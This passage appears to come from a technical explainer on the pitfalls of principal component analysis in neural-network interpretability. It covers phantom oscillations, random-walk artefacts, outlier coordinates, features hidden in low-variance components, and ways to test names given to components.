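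$$\sum_d K(d)\cos\frac{2\pi k(i+d)}{12} = \lambda_k \cos\frac{2\pi k i}{12}, \qquad \lambda_k = \sum_d K(d)\cos\frac{2\pi k d}{12} .$$

(Expanding the cosine on the left also gives sine terms, but these cancel because $K(d) = K(-d)$.) The result is the wave multiplied by a number, so the wave is an eigenvector. A sine wave with the same number of cycles is also an eigenvector, with the same eigenvalue. $K$ affects only the eigenvalues.

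For example, let the similarity be 1 for a month with itself and fall by one sixth for each month of separation, reaching 0 after six months. The constant vector has an eigenvalue of 6, which centring removes. The sine and cosine with one cycle per year each have an eigenvalue of 2.49 and together account for 83 per cent of what remains. Plotting one against the other gives a circle.

The components themselves are waves if the matrix holds the covariances between coordinates, such as the time points of a recording, but the waves appear in the scores if it holds the dot products between centred data points. In *Physical meaning of principal component analysis for classical lattice systems*, Park (2024) derives the corresponding result for physical systems on a regular grid. Dyer and Kording trace an early case to 1992, when researchers found wave-shaped components by applying PCA to natural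 images, in which nearby pixels are similar.

Principal components can oscillate even when the individual signals don't. In 2023 the neuroscientist Maxwell Shinn named these components "phantom oscillations" and showed, as Dyer and Kording recount, that they arise when signals are smooth or when copies of a signal are shifted in time. Konstantin (2012) made a vector out of 50 random levels, each repeated five times, and then made 1,000 copies, each shifted by a random amount. The principal components were sine waves because every shift was equally likely, so the covariance between two positions depended only on the distance between them.

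Small shifts have a similar effect. If a response $z(t)$ arrives slightly early or late by an amount $\tau$, then

$$z(t+\tau) \approx z(t) + \tau z'(t) ,$$

so PCA can find one component shaped like the response and another shaped like its rate of change. *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* describes this in recordings from a memory experiment, where the second and third components closely resembled the first and second derivatives of the leading one. The paper attributes the resemblance to pooling neurons from different sessions, in which the responses began at slightly different times. Something similar could happen in a language model if a researcher compares activations by token position and a key word comes one token later in some prompts than in others.

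### Random walks that look purposeful

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, worked out what PCA does to a random walk, in which each point is the previous point plus an independent random step. In a space with many more dimensions than there are steps, the steps are nearly orthogonal and have nearly equal lengths. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared distance between two points on the walk is then approximately proportional to the number of steps between them. Similarity therefore depends only on separation, as it does on a ring, but the walk has two ends.

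For a long walk of $n$ steps, the score on component $k$ after $t$ steps follows $\cos(\pi k t/n)$, and the component's share of the variance is

$$\frac{6}{\pi^2 k^2} .$$

The first three components hold about 61, 15 and 7 per cent of the variance, and the first twelve together hold about 95 per cent. A random walk through thousands of dimensions therefore looks mostly confined to two or three. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein simulated 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions and found excellent agreement with the formulas.

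Scores on the first component move from one extreme to the other over the whole walk, which can be misread as steady progress. Scores on the second move away from their starting value and return, which can be misread as a temporary phase. Plotting the second against the first gives a parabola, because $\cos 2\theta = 2\cos^2\theta - 1$. Other pairs give looping figures known as Lissajous curves. According to *Spaghetti's Shadows are Spirali-Shaped*, people had found such loops in plots of network training, and periodic patterns in a 1994 book on human genetics, before they had this explanation.

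A network's parameters change a little at each training step, so each point on their path stays close to the one before, as in a random walk. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein recorded the parameters of ResNet-50, an image classifier with about 25 million of them, at different stages of training. In the middle of training, the plots strongly resembled those of a random walk, but the first component held more variance than it would in such a walk, and by the end it dominated. Adding a constant drift to a random walk has the same effect, because the first component captures the drift and the others behave as they would without it. For ResNet-50, the parabola is therefore weak evidence of anything, but the excess variance in the first component suggests that the network kept moving in a consistent direction. In a simple linear classifier, by contrast, the variances of all components except the first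 had flattened out by mid-training, more like those of a random walk that is continually pulled back towards a centre.

The residual stream of a transformer also has memory, since each layer adds its output to what is already there. If the outputs of different layers were unrelated, the activation for one token would perform a random walk through the layers. The 2025 forum post *the purposeful drunkard* warns that people have interpreted the first two components of layer-by-layer activations as one behaviour that develops with depth and another that peaks in the middle layers and then subsides, although a random walk gives the same two curves. Its author had made the same mistake with a sampling algorithm. Every large-scale measurement suggested that the sampler was unbiased, but its path looked purposeful under PCA, so he and a colleague concluded that it must be biased in some hidden direction.

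A plot of average activations at each token position can be misread in the same way. If nearby positions have similar averages, one component may well peak halfway through the text, and a reader might name it "middle of the document".

One commenter on the post argues that a turning point in such a curve can still be meaningful. In a system that develops in stages, they say, the first component tends to track how far the development has progressed, and the second turns around at the midpoint of that development, even when this is far from the middle of the run. The commenter had seen this in a few systems but had only a partial proof. A random walk that takes larger steps at the start would also turn early, so this interpretation needs independent evidence, such as a change in the network's behaviour at the turning point.

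Another commenter suggested comparing the eigenvalues with those of shuffled data. But shuffling also destroys the similarity between neighbouring points, so a random walk would easily pass this test. A random walk with the same step sizes would be a fairer comparison.

### Waves that reflect the training text

Language models represent the months of the year as a circle and historical years as a curve with ripples. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain these shapes with the same mathematics. They start with word embedding models, which are simple models that learn one vector per word from which words appear near each other. Write $P_i$ for the frequency of word $i$ and $P_{ij}$ for the frequency with which words $i$ and $j$ occur close together. Such a model approximately learns the leading eigenvectors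 of a matrix with entries close to

$$\log\frac{P_{ij}}{P_i P_j} ,$$

which is large when two words occur together more often than chance would predict. For two months, this number depends mostly on how far apart they are in the year. The scores of the months on the principal components are therefore sines and cosines, and the first two draw a circle.

The association between two years falls off roughly exponentially with the time between them. The variance of a component with frequency $k$ is then proportional to $1/(1 + \sigma^2 k^2)$, where $\sigma$ sets how slowly the association fades. At high frequencies this variance falls as $1/k^2$, as it does for a random walk, so the curve of the years can look much like a random walk's path. But a random walk's points are in order because each one is generated from the one before, while the model had to learn the order of the years from text.

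Karkada and colleagues' predictions agreed well with the representations in both word embeddings and large language models. In one experiment, they removed all co-occurrences between months from the Wikipedia statistics, and the months still formed a circle in the right order. This happens because many other words are seasonal. "Ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" does the opposite, so each month's position can be recovered from the words that occur near it. A handful of strongly seasonal words was enough to restore the order, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not. In the theory, the eigenvalues and the gaps between them grow with the number of seasonal words, so by the Davis–Kahan theorem, changing the 144 entries for pairs of months hardly rotates the leading eigenvectors.

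The proofs cover only word embeddings, not the context that language models also use. For example, Karkada and colleagues found that when a prompt makes clear that "May" is a month, the circle becomes rounder from layer to layer.

*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) extends the account to other symmetries. For the months, they rotated the predicted scores on the first four components to fit the scores from a small Wikipedia corpus, then compared the two. The average cosine was 0.96, compared with 0.35 when they shuffled the labels. The rotation is why even shuffled labels scored above zero. They also examined the 24 major and minor chords in 371 Bach chorales. The statistics change little when all the chords are transposed or inverted, and the predicted arrangement matched the learned one with an average cosine of 0.98.

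Their third case concerns stars and other objects in the sky, which earlier researchers had reported that language models represent as points on a sphere. Storan and colleagues re-examined seven models and found that in five of them the components came in groups of three, five and seven. These are the sizes of the first three families of spherical harmonics, the equivalent of sines and cosines on a sphere. Two numbers are enough to specify a position in the sky, but these three families take up 15 components. Naming each component separately would therefore give 15 names to parts of a single description of position.

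The circle of months is therefore real structure that the model learned from its training text, but the sine and the cosine are not separate semantic factors. The circle alone also doesn't show that the model uses it. Karkada and colleagues cite other experiments in which language models use such shapes to do addition with cyclic quantities and to decide where to break a line.

### A network that predicts nuclear properties

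In *From Neurons to Neutrons*, Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024) checked whether phantom oscillations could explain their components. They trained a network to predict properties of atomic nuclei, such as the binding energy that holds a nucleus together, from the numbers of protons and neutrons. The network learned a vector for each number, and the leading components of these vectors arranged the numbers in a helix.

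Helices combine a steady trend with oscillations, so the researchers asked whether the components were meaningful. They first set the scores on all but a small number of components to zero and found that the network kept most of its accuracy. This confirms that the leading components carry useful information, but phantom oscillations might produce the same result, because the slow waves of a smooth variable are enough to recover its approximate value.

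Their other evidence is stronger. One of the leading components separated even numbers of protons from odd ones. Smoothness makes such a leading component less likely, because it makes neighbouring numbers similar. In the formula for $\lambda_k$, a similarity that falls steadily with distance gives little variance to a wave that alternates at every step. Protons and neutrons tend to form pairs, so whether their numbers are even or odd affects the energy of a nucleus. Also, the helix appeared only in networks that had learned to predict binding energy, although every network received the same kind of numbers as input.

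Kitouni and colleagues then stretched the helix along its axis, which shifted the predicted energies by a constant amount. Widening it made the predicted energy drop more sharply away from the most stable nuclei. The network therefore uses the helix to calculate energies, even if smoothness contributed to its shape.

### The scale of the coordinates

In the four-point example from the beginning, the first component was $(0.8, 0.6)$ and held 83 per cent of the variance. Multiplying every vertical coordinate by 10 changes the covariance matrix to

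$$\begin{pmatrix} 89 & 480 \\ 480 & 6100 \end{pmatrix} .$$

The eigenvalues are now about 6,138 and 51. The first component is $(0.08, 1.00)$, less than five degrees from vertical, and it holds 99 per cent of the variance. Converting it back to the old units doesn't restore the old component. In those units, a step along it moves a point 0.8 units sideways for every unit upwards, compared with 1.3 before.

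If one coordinate of a layer becomes ten times larger and the weights applied to it become ten times smaller, a simple network's output stays exactly the same, but the layer's principal components change.

Trained transformers often have a few residual-stream coordinates with far larger values than the rest, sometimes only at certain tokens, such as the first in a text. Suppose a layer has 4,096 coordinates, each normally with a variance of 1, and one of them jumps to 3,000 at the first token of every 1,000-token text. That coordinate's variance rises to about 9,000. The first component then points almost exactly along it and accounts for 69 per cent of the total variance, even though the other 999 tokens in each text have nearly the same score on that component. Anyone who reported only the explained variance might conclude that the activations were close to one-dimensional.

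Very unequal scales can also cause rounding errors. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) points out that forming the covariance matrix squares the ratio between singular values. A ratio above $10^8$ becomes one above $10^{16}$, and double-precision arithmetic rounds the smaller eigenvalue to zero. Applying the singular value decomposition directly to the centred data avoids the squaring.

A common remedy for unequal scales is to standardise, or divide each coordinate by its standard deviation. In the four-point example, this gives the same result whether or not the vertical coordinate has been multiplied by 10. Both variances become 1, so the components lie at exactly 45 degrees, and the first again holds 83 per cent of the variance. Standardising makes sense when the units are arbitrary, as in a table that mixes lengths and weights. With activations, it can discard useful differences in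 variance, so that a coordinate that hardly varies, perhaps because it carries only noise, counts as much as any other.

Standardising would also shrink whatever signal the outlying coordinate normally carries. In the example with 4,096 coordinates, it would divide that coordinate by about 95 at every token, including the 999 where its value is ordinary. Leaving the first token out of the calculation would remove the outlier without shrinking that signal. Scaling every activation to the same length, as Liu and Han did before applying ICA, would keep the token but reduce the coordinate's share of the variance from 69 per cent to about 0.1 per cent.

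Whitening, the first step of ICA, gives the data equal variance in every direction, so PCA could no longer rank components by variance. It also magnifies directions in which the original data barely varied, along with any noise in them.

Steering with a component of standardised data requires converting it back to the model's units by multiplying each entry by its coordinate's standard deviation. If the component had equal entries for all 4,096 coordinates, the outlying coordinate's entry would become about 95 times as large as the others and account for 69 per cent of the steering vector's squared length.

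## What the leading components leave out

People who run PCA usually keep the components that hold most of the variance, perhaps 90 or 98 per cent of it, and discard the rest. This is safe for studying a model only if the model's output doesn't depend on the discarded components. But the output can depend on a direction along which the model's activations hardly vary.

### A network that answers two questions

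Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained small networks to answer two yes-or-no questions about a list of 32 binary inputs. The easy question is whether one particular input is 1. The hard question is whether the sum of four other inputs is odd. Changing any one of those four inputs reverses the hard answer, so even three of them together give no clue to it. The remaining inputs are noise. (The paper's appendix gives the number of inputs as 64 and adds that the easy input appeared in four copies, which made the results slightly more pronounced.)

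After training, the networks answered both questions perfectly on lists they had not seen before. The researchers then recorded the activations of the last hidden layer, whose 64 units feed directly into the two outputs. To measure how strongly this layer represents each answer, they used linear regression to predict the activations from that answer alone, and calculated the share of the variance that the prediction explained. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up paper, reports that the easy answer explained over 50 per cent of the variance and the hard one only around 5 per cent.

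A plot of the first two principal components shows two clusters, one for each easy answer, with the hard answers mixed in both. Someone who saw only this plot might conclude that the network computes just the easy answer. With one easy question, the hard answer appeared on the third component. Each extra easy question moved it one component later, so with four it was on the sixth.

Lampinen and colleagues also tested one network with only some of its components. With the first two, it still answered the easy question perfectly, but its answers to the hard question were no better than guesses until the researchers kept at least four. When they removed the leading components instead, the network failed on the easy question first.

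Next, for each question, they subtracted the activations typical of "no" from those typical of "yes", and added or subtracted multiples of this difference. The difference for the easy question could flip every easy answer without changing any hard ones. The difference for the hard question could flip every hard answer and affected the easy answers only when the push was extremely large. The network therefore uses both directions, and flipping the hard answers took a much smaller push.

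### How a small signal can have a large effect

A later layer can amplify a small signal by multiplying it by a large weight. Suppose a layer has two independent coordinates, one for each answer, and the next layer multiplies each by its own weight to get a score. A positive score means "yes".

| Answer | Value of the coordinate | Variance | Weight | Score | Push needed to flip it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
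| Easy | 3 or −3 | 9 | 2 | 6 or −6 | just over 3 |
| Hard | 0.3 or −0.3 | 0.09 | 20 | 6 or −6 | just over 0.3 |

The first component holds 99 per cent of the variance, but the two scores are equally large because the output's high sensitivity to the hard coordinate makes up for that coordinate's low variance. The usual conversion of scores to probabilities gives each of the network's answers a probability of 99.75 per cent. If we keep only the first component, the hard score is always zero and the network gives "yes" and "no" equal probability.

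The large weight also magnifies any noise along the hard coordinate, so noise limits how small a useful signal can be. With random noise of standard deviation 0.1, the next layer's hard answer would still be correct about 99.9 per cent of the time, because only noise of more than three standard deviations could reverse it. Variation along the easy coordinate, however large, doesn't affect the hard score because that coordinate has zero weight in it.

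This mechanism would explain why Lampinen and colleagues needed a smaller push to flip the hard answers. The experiment doesn't prove it, since a smaller push would also be enough if the network were less sure of those answers.

### What determines a feature's variance

The networks learned the easy answer almost immediately. Even before training, a linear classifier could decode it from the last hidden layer with at least 98 per cent accuracy. The variance it explained kept growing long after the networks had learned it, especially while they were learning the hard answer. When Lampinen and colleagues trained the networks on the hard question first, the gap in explained variance narrowed, but the easy answer still came to explain more than the hard one soon after they introduced it.

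Part of the remaining gap arises because a network can compute a hard answer in several ways. For example, to check whether exactly one of X and Y is true, it can check that at least one is true and that they aren't both true, or it can check for "X without Y" and "Y without X" separately. These methods produce different intermediate results, and a regression on the final answer alone leaves out some of their variance, which lowers the figure for the hard answer. The researchers therefore repeated the regression with all 16 possible patterns of the four hard inputs. For networks that had learned the hard question first, the gap then disappeared or, in some cases, reversed slightly in favour of the hard question.

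Features present in 10 per cent of the examples also explained less variance than equally difficult features present in 50 per cent, although the networks computed all of them perfectly. Lampinen and colleagues point out that a rare feature gets fewer effective training updates. But some of the difference is arithmetic, because a yes-or-no feature with frequency $p$ contributes variance in proportion to $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 for the common feature and 0.09 for the rare one. Even if both moved the activations equally far, the rare one would explain only 36 per cent as much variance.

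In transformers that gave several answers in sequence, the earlier answers generally had more variance in the layer just before the output. The number of possible answers also strongly affected the variance in that layer. Which noun was the subject of a sentence explained much more variance than whether that noun was singular or plural. In the simple networks, adding layers increased the gap between easy and hard features, while making the layers wider had little effect.

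The bias toward easy features sometimes reverses. In one experiment, image classifiers had to identify the colour, texture and shape of a single object. Colour was the easiest to learn, and it had the most variance in ordinary convolutional networks, but shape had the most in ResNets, which have connections that skip layers. When the images contained two more objects and each property had only two possible labels, colour and texture had more variance than shape in ResNets. The hard answer also came to have slightly more variance than the easy one in the two-question networks when the researchers trained them to convergence with Adam, a common training algorithm, and moderate dropout, which switches off random units during training. Earlier in those runs, the easy answer had more variance. So we can't predict from a feature's difficulty alone how early it will appear among the components.

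### Language in the last two per cent

The networks in these experiments were tiny, but something similar happens in some real language models. Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, gave 21 models the same 1,012 sentences in ten languages. At each layer they found the smallest number of components that held 98 per cent of the variance, with a minimum of two. They trained one linear probe to identify the language from those components and another from the remainder. Random guessing would be right 10 per cent of the time.

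Two components were enough to reach 98 per cent of the variance in the middle layers of the Qwen3 models, SmolLM3 and all but the smallest BLOOM model, even though activations in the largest Qwen3 model have 5,120 coordinates. The probe on those two components did no better than guessing. The probe on the remainder was right 96 to 99 per cent of the time according to the main text, and at least 99 per cent according to the appendix.

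The OPT and XGLM families showed no such split. Probes on their leading components identified the language about as well as probes on the full activations. But at the layers where the languages overlapped most, these models needed between 464 and 3,477 components to reach 98 per cent of the variance. One XGLM model needed 1,702 of its 2,048 components, so the 98 per cent rule discarded relatively little. The difference between the families may therefore reflect how concentrated their variance is more than how they represent language. A few outlying coordinates could produce such concentration. The smallest BLOOM model was in between. It needed 20 components at the corresponding layer, and the accuracy of the probe on its leading components never fell below 77 per cent.

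Discarding the low-variance components had already distorted a measure of how much languages share their representations. The measure keeps the components that hold 98 per cent of the variance, fits a Gaussian to each language's tokens, and calculates the fraction of tokens that fit another language's Gaussian better than their own. Researchers had taken a high fraction to mean that the languages share a representation. If the Gaussians for all ten languages were identical, a token would fit its own language best about one time in ten, and the measure would be 0.9. Holmström and colleagues found values of 0.90 for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and 0.89 for SmolLM3, as would be expected if the retained components contained no information about language.

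The same PCA-based measure was 0.03 for one of the larger XGLM models and for the largest OPT model, which was trained mostly on English text. But when Holmström and colleagues fine-tuned both models on tasks in English and tested them in other languages, the XGLM model scored 0.55 on average and the OPT model 0.41. An alternative measure uses the full activations and is based on how often a token's nearest neighbours come from other languages. Across the 21 models, its rank correlation with the scores in other languages was 0.90, compared with 0.52 for the PCA-based measure.

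A successful probe shows that the language can be recovered from the remainder, but the model may not use the same directions. It must carry the information somehow, because later layers receive only the residual stream and a model that reads French usually continues in French. Testing whether it uses the probe's directions would require changing the activations along them and checking whether the model writes in a different language.

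### Simplified models on unfamiliar data

Even a test of the model's output can miss what the discarded components do if it uses only data like the training data. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2023) showed this with small transformers trained on strings of nested brackets, with 20 kinds of bracket and up to ten open at once. To choose the right closing bracket, the model has to find the most recent bracket that is still open.

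An attention head is a part of a transformer that determines which earlier positions to take information from. It computes two kinds of vectors: a query at the current position and a key at every position it can read from. The larger the dot product of the query and a key, the more information the head takes from that key's position. Friedman and colleagues collected a head's keys and queries from 1,000 training strings and found their leading singular vectors using a calculation closely related to PCA. They then replaced every key and query with its projection onto the first few of these vectors.

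The simplified model with only four dimensions made nearly all the same predictions as the original on patterns of opening and closing brackets that had occurred in training. On new patterns, it often disagreed with the original, which was still almost perfect. A version with eight dimensions failed on some strings with 11 or 12 open brackets, more than any training string had, although the original handled them correctly.

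The leading directions seem to capture coarse information, such as whether a bracket's depth is odd or even. That would be enough when only two brackets are open, because one depth is odd and the other even. With six open, three have odd depths and three have even ones, so the head needs finer information to choose among brackets of the same parity. When either model chose wrongly at the shallower depths, it tended to pick a bracket two levels too high or too low, which has the same parity as the right one.

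Friedman and colleagues suggest two possible reasons for the failures. The directions came from training strings alone, so they may omit variation that appears only in new strings. Including new strings in the calculation could correct this. Or the training strings may contain the necessary features, but with too little variance for them to appear among the leading directions, in which case more varied data might not help.

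The results were similar for larger models trained to predict the next character of Java programs. Simplifying a head changed more predictions in JavaScript, PHP and Go, which the models had not seen in training, than in Java. The effect was largest for names that had already appeared in the program. When the researchers reduced one head, which appears to copy earlier text, from 64 dimensions to 16, the model kept 75 per cent of its correct predictions of such names in Java, but as few as 61 per cent in an unfamiliar language. The gap was smaller for spaces and Java keywords, and the researchers found none for Java programs with deeper nesting than in training. They suggest that nearby text often gives enough clues in these cases.

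A simplified model can also do better than the original. When Friedman and colleagues made the bracket model's head take information only from the best match, the model became slightly more accurate on deeply nested strings. This simplification doesn't use PCA or any other calculation on the data, but someone who studied only the simplified model would overestimate how well the original handles deep nesting.

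### When variance is the right criterion

Ignoring variance doesn't solve the problem. In the follow-up, Lampinen and colleagues point out that most directions in the last hidden layer of their two-question network don't matter to its outputs. The layer has 64 dimensions, but each of the two outputs depends on one weighted sum of the activations. Changes at right angles to both sets of weights span 62 of the 64 dimensions and can't affect either output. A low-variance component chosen at random is therefore likely to have little effect on the outputs.

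Keeping the highest-variance components minimises the squared error of the compressed vectors, but it preserves the model's output only if the later layers don't depend heavily on what is discarded. It came fairly close to preserving the output in the StyleGAN2 face model, where the first 100 components kept nearly all the overall details of each face.

Leading components are also a sensible place to start. The clusters in the two-question network reflect the easy answer, which is half of what the network computes, and pushing the activations along the easy answer's direction changes the output. Variance can also influence what another network learns from the same activations. Lampinen and colleagues trained new classifiers on the activations to predict a label that the easy and hard answers predicted equally well. When both answers were highly predictive, the classifiers relied more on the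 easy one.

In the follow-up, Lampinen and colleagues warn of a "streetlight effect", in which researchers study the features that are easiest to find and neglect others that the system also needs. Interventions don't fully prevent this, because researchers usually use PCA, regression or clustering to choose which directions to test. A successful intervention confirms that the tested direction matters, but it doesn't show whether untested directions matter too. A strong push along one direction can also hide the contribution of another. Sparse autoencoders may have a similar bias, because they are trained to minimize the squared error in reconstructing the activations, and high-variance features contribute most to that error.

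Some computations might not be visible in any simple direction. For example, homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it, so a system can use information that no linear probe would find. The encryption is too slow for many practical purposes, and Lampinen and colleagues suggest that similar limits may push neural networks towards simpler representations.

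One recommendation is to describe a system's behaviour as completely as possible and then check how much of it the known features explain. This is easy for the two-question network, because accuracy on the hard question falls to chance when only two components remain, which shows that those components leave out something the network needs to answer it. It is much harder for a language model, since nobody has a complete list of what it can do.

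## Naming a component and testing the name

People usually name an image generator's components after what changes in a few traversals. With text, they sort the examples by score and read the ones at the top and bottom. Sparse autoencoder features also have to be interpreted. *RAVEL* (2024) points out that neither sparse autoencoders nor PCA produce features with obvious meanings.

In *The Language of Approval*, Goyal, Lambert and Chandrasekharan (2026) used both human readers and a language model to name components of Reddit posts. An encoder turned each post into 384 numbers, and they kept the top ten components, which accounted for about 56 per cent of the variance. For each component, they read the 30 highest-scoring and 30 lowest-scoring posts and gave the same 60 to GPT-5. They asked it for the three most plausible interpretations, in order, each with a name of at most five words, an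 explanation of at most two sentences, and a snippet from each end as evidence. GPT-5's interpretations matched their own, which they say strengthened their confidence.

The first component was named "narrow help-requests vs. broad engagement prompts". A post scoring one standard deviation higher on it had 43 per cent higher odds of being among its community's most upvoted, so the name became part of a finding about which posts Reddit users upvote.

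Asking for three interpretations is sensible because it shows when several names fit. But both readers saw the same 60 posts, so their agreement isn't evidence that the names fit other posts. If the component scores of the roughly 813,000 posts in the upvote analysis were normally distributed, the top 30 would lie about four standard deviations or more above the mean. The 43 per cent figure is for a change of one standard deviation and was estimated mostly from posts nearer the middle. Goyal and colleagues also repeated the analysis on two separate periods and found a correlation of 0.76 between the estimated effects, which supports the effects but doesn't test the names.

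### From the two ends to a meaning

The reasoning behind such a name usually goes like this:

1. The component carries a lot of variance.
2. The examples at its two ends differ in attribute A.
3. Therefore the component represents A.

A component's variance adds little to the case for its name. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) found a correlation of only 0.02 between the variance of a sparse autoencoder feature and how well a short description predicted the feature's activations.

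An attribute can differ clearly between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring examples and still explain little of the variation in a component's scores. If attribute A has a correlation of 0.3 with the scores, and both are normally distributed, then among 10,000 examples about 25 of the 30 with the highest scores will have more of A than average, and about 25 of the 30 with the lowest scores will have less. Few people reading those 60 examples would doubt that the component should be named after A. Yet A accounts for only 9 per cent of the variance in the scores, and over all 10,000 examples, guessing from the sign of the score whether A is above or below average would be right only 60 per cent of the time. As many as eleven mutually uncorrelated attributes could each have a correlation of 0.3 with the same component, and the extreme examples would support naming it after any of them equally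 well.

The tokens that activate a component moderately may also differ from those that activate it most. Cunningham and colleagues plotted the tokens that activate one coordinate of a small language model's residual stream. Apostrophes made up a large fraction of the highest activations but very little of the middle and lower range.

A component may reflect an attribute other than the one it is named for, including one that nobody would notice by reading the text. *Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language* (2026) checks whether the first component merely reflects the length of the activation vectors, by correlating the two and repeating PCA after scaling every vector to the same length. A name can also be the opposite of the correct one. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), the best single feature for detecting that a historical figure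 was male responded to references to women.

People also find meaning in directions that nobody selected for meaning. Wang and Ponce's participants found random directions no harder to describe than the ones that changed the picture most.

### The same component in new data

The following checks are ordered roughly from least to most work, and all use the same example, which is invented, including its numbers. Suppose someone averages a language model's activations over each of 2,000 emails, giving a vector of 1,000 numbers per email, and runs principal component analysis on the vectors. The third component accounts for 6 per cent of the variance. Its highest-scoring emails come from banks and lawyers, and its lowest-scoring ones are notes between friends, so the person names it "formality".

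A name for a component is worth little if a new sample doesn't produce the same direction. To compare two directions, one takes the cosine of the angle between them and ignores its sign. To compare the first $q$ components as a group, put the old ones in the columns of $V$ and the new ones in the columns of $V'$, and compute the singular values of

$$V^\top V' .$$

These are the cosines of the angles between the two subspaces. They all equal 1 if the subspaces are the same, and a value near 0 means that one subspace contains a direction that the other lacks.

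In the fictitious example, a second set of 2,000 emails gives a third component with a cosine of 0.96 to the old one. Two random directions in 1,000 dimensions would typically have a cosine of about 0.03, so the name survives. It would have failed if the old component had had a cosine of 0.72 with the new third component and 0.68 with the new fourth. The matrix for the two components might then be

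$$V^\top V' = \begin{pmatrix} 0.72 & 0.68 \\ -0.68 & 0.72 \end{pmatrix} ,$$

and both of its singular values are 0.99. The plane would have come back almost unchanged while the two directions in it had turned by more than 40 degrees.

Whether a direction reappears across training runs doesn't determine whether it can be named. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) reports that features found in several runs were easier to explain on average, but a significant fraction of those found in only one run also scored well on explainability.

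### Comparison with meaningless directions

Shuffling each coordinate's values separately among the emails preserves its variance but destroys its correlations with the other coordinates. If the 1,000 coordinates have equal variances, the largest component of the shuffled data will hold about 0.3 per cent of the total variance. There would be no reason to name a component that held no more than that. The fictitious component holds 6 per cent and passes this test easily, but the waves that PCA finds in any smooth series would pass it too.

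A harder comparison is to put random directions through the same naming procedure, which requires a measure of success. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a convenient one for a model that predicts protein structures. A judge sees four excerpts that activate a feature and one that doesn't, and tries to pick out the intruder. The paper counts a feature as interpretable if the judge is right at least half the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. It includes trials at different levels of activation so that the result doesn't depend only on the extremes. The choice of threshold matters, since 61 of the 141 features passed a weaker test that required only a statistically significant improvement on guessing.

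Judges find the intruder in 82 per cent of trials for the fictitious component. For 50 random directions, they average 28 per cent, and score 46 per cent on the best one. They can beat the chance rate of 20 per cent on random directions because each contains a little of every leading component. If they had also scored 80 per cent on random directions, their success on the fictitious component would not have been evidence for that component in particular.

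Researchers can also run the procedure on an untrained copy of the network, with random weights. Several studies of sparse autoencoders do this, or something close to it, using automated explanation scores. In the version that *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) describes, a language model writes a description of a feature from examples and then predicts which new sequences activate it. The score is the share of correct predictions. (The mix of sequences therefore matters. If 90 per cent of them didn't activate the feature, always answering "no" would score 0.9.)

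*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) found that features from transformers with random parameters could get explanation scores similar to those of features from trained transformers. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) left the language model unchanged but froze parts of the autoencoders at random values. These autoencoders scored nearly as well as fully trained ones. In a variant that fixed each feature's activation pattern to a random projection, about 30 per cent of the features still scored above 0.7.

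An untrained transformer still passes on information about which words are in the text, so a description such as "the word *invoice*" can be accurate even though the network has learned nothing. In the fictitious example, the best component of the untrained copy scores 44 per cent on the intruder test. Vocabulary alone therefore explains some of the pattern in the emails, but the score it produces is well short of 82 per cent.

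### Predicting scores from the name

If "formality" is the right name for a component, someone who knows only that word should be able to predict the scores of emails that weren't used to choose the name. Cunningham and colleagues automate this check for language model features. GPT-4 reads five text fragments with very high activations and writes a description of the feature. GPT-3.5 then uses the description to predict the activation at every token of ten other fragments, five with high activations and five chosen at random. The description's score is the correlation between the predicted and true activations.

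A description that sounds reasonable can still score poorly. "Legal terms and court case references" scored 0.19 and "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11, while a description about the letter W scored 0.55. Scores fell significantly when all the test fragments were random. Cunningham and colleagues warn that small random samples underestimate a description's accuracy because they contain few strong activations. However, a test in which half the examples are extreme is also easier than one that uses only ordinary examples.

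Matched counterexamples are a more specific test. Liu and Han labelled one component of GPT-2 "gaming language" and compared its scores on two sentences with the same structure. The score was 21.5 for an instruction to a team not to fight before a certain stage of a video game, and 0.2 for a sentence about not leaving before dinner. A component for instructions or warnings should have scored high on both. When a pattern was ambiguous, they also looked at examples from the middle of the range, near zero and at the opposite end before choosing a label.

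In the fictitious example, a judge rates the formality of 200 new emails picked at random. The ratings correlate at 0.45 with the component's scores, which leaves 80 per cent of the variance unexplained. A second judge rates the extent to which each email is written on behalf of an organisation, and those ratings correlate at 0.70 with the scores. The two sets of ratings correlate at 0.64 with each other. Since $0.64 \times 0.70 \approx 0.45$, the correlation for formality is about what we would expect if formality were related to the scores only because organisations tend to write formally. Counterexamples to the formality label also fit this explanation. A formal letter of condolence between neighbours scores low, and a chatty newsletter from a shop scores high.

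So "formality" fails as a name for the component, and "speaking for an organisation" replaces it. The new name has to be tested on new emails, because someone who tries enough names on the same 200 will eventually find one that fits by luck. On another 200 emails, the new name's correlation with the component is 0.68.

### Other attributes along the traversal

A name that predicts a component's scores well can still fail when tested with traversals from many starting points. It fails if the named attribute often doesn't change, or if something else changes just as much.

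In the fictitious example, the model writes replies to 300 varied emails, first normally and then with the component's score raised by two standard deviations. The share of replies written on behalf of an organisation rises from 30 to 66 per cent, and the average length rises from 90 words to 150. Equally large steps in random directions raise the average length only to 95 words, so the extra length isn't just a side effect of disturbing the model. The direction is entangled with length, so anyone who used it as an "organisation" control would also get longer emails.

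This check is limited by its list of attributes to measure. Nobody would have discovered the change in length without counting words, and there may be other changes that nobody thought to measure. Asking someone who doesn't know the component's name to describe how pairs of replies differ can help extend the list.
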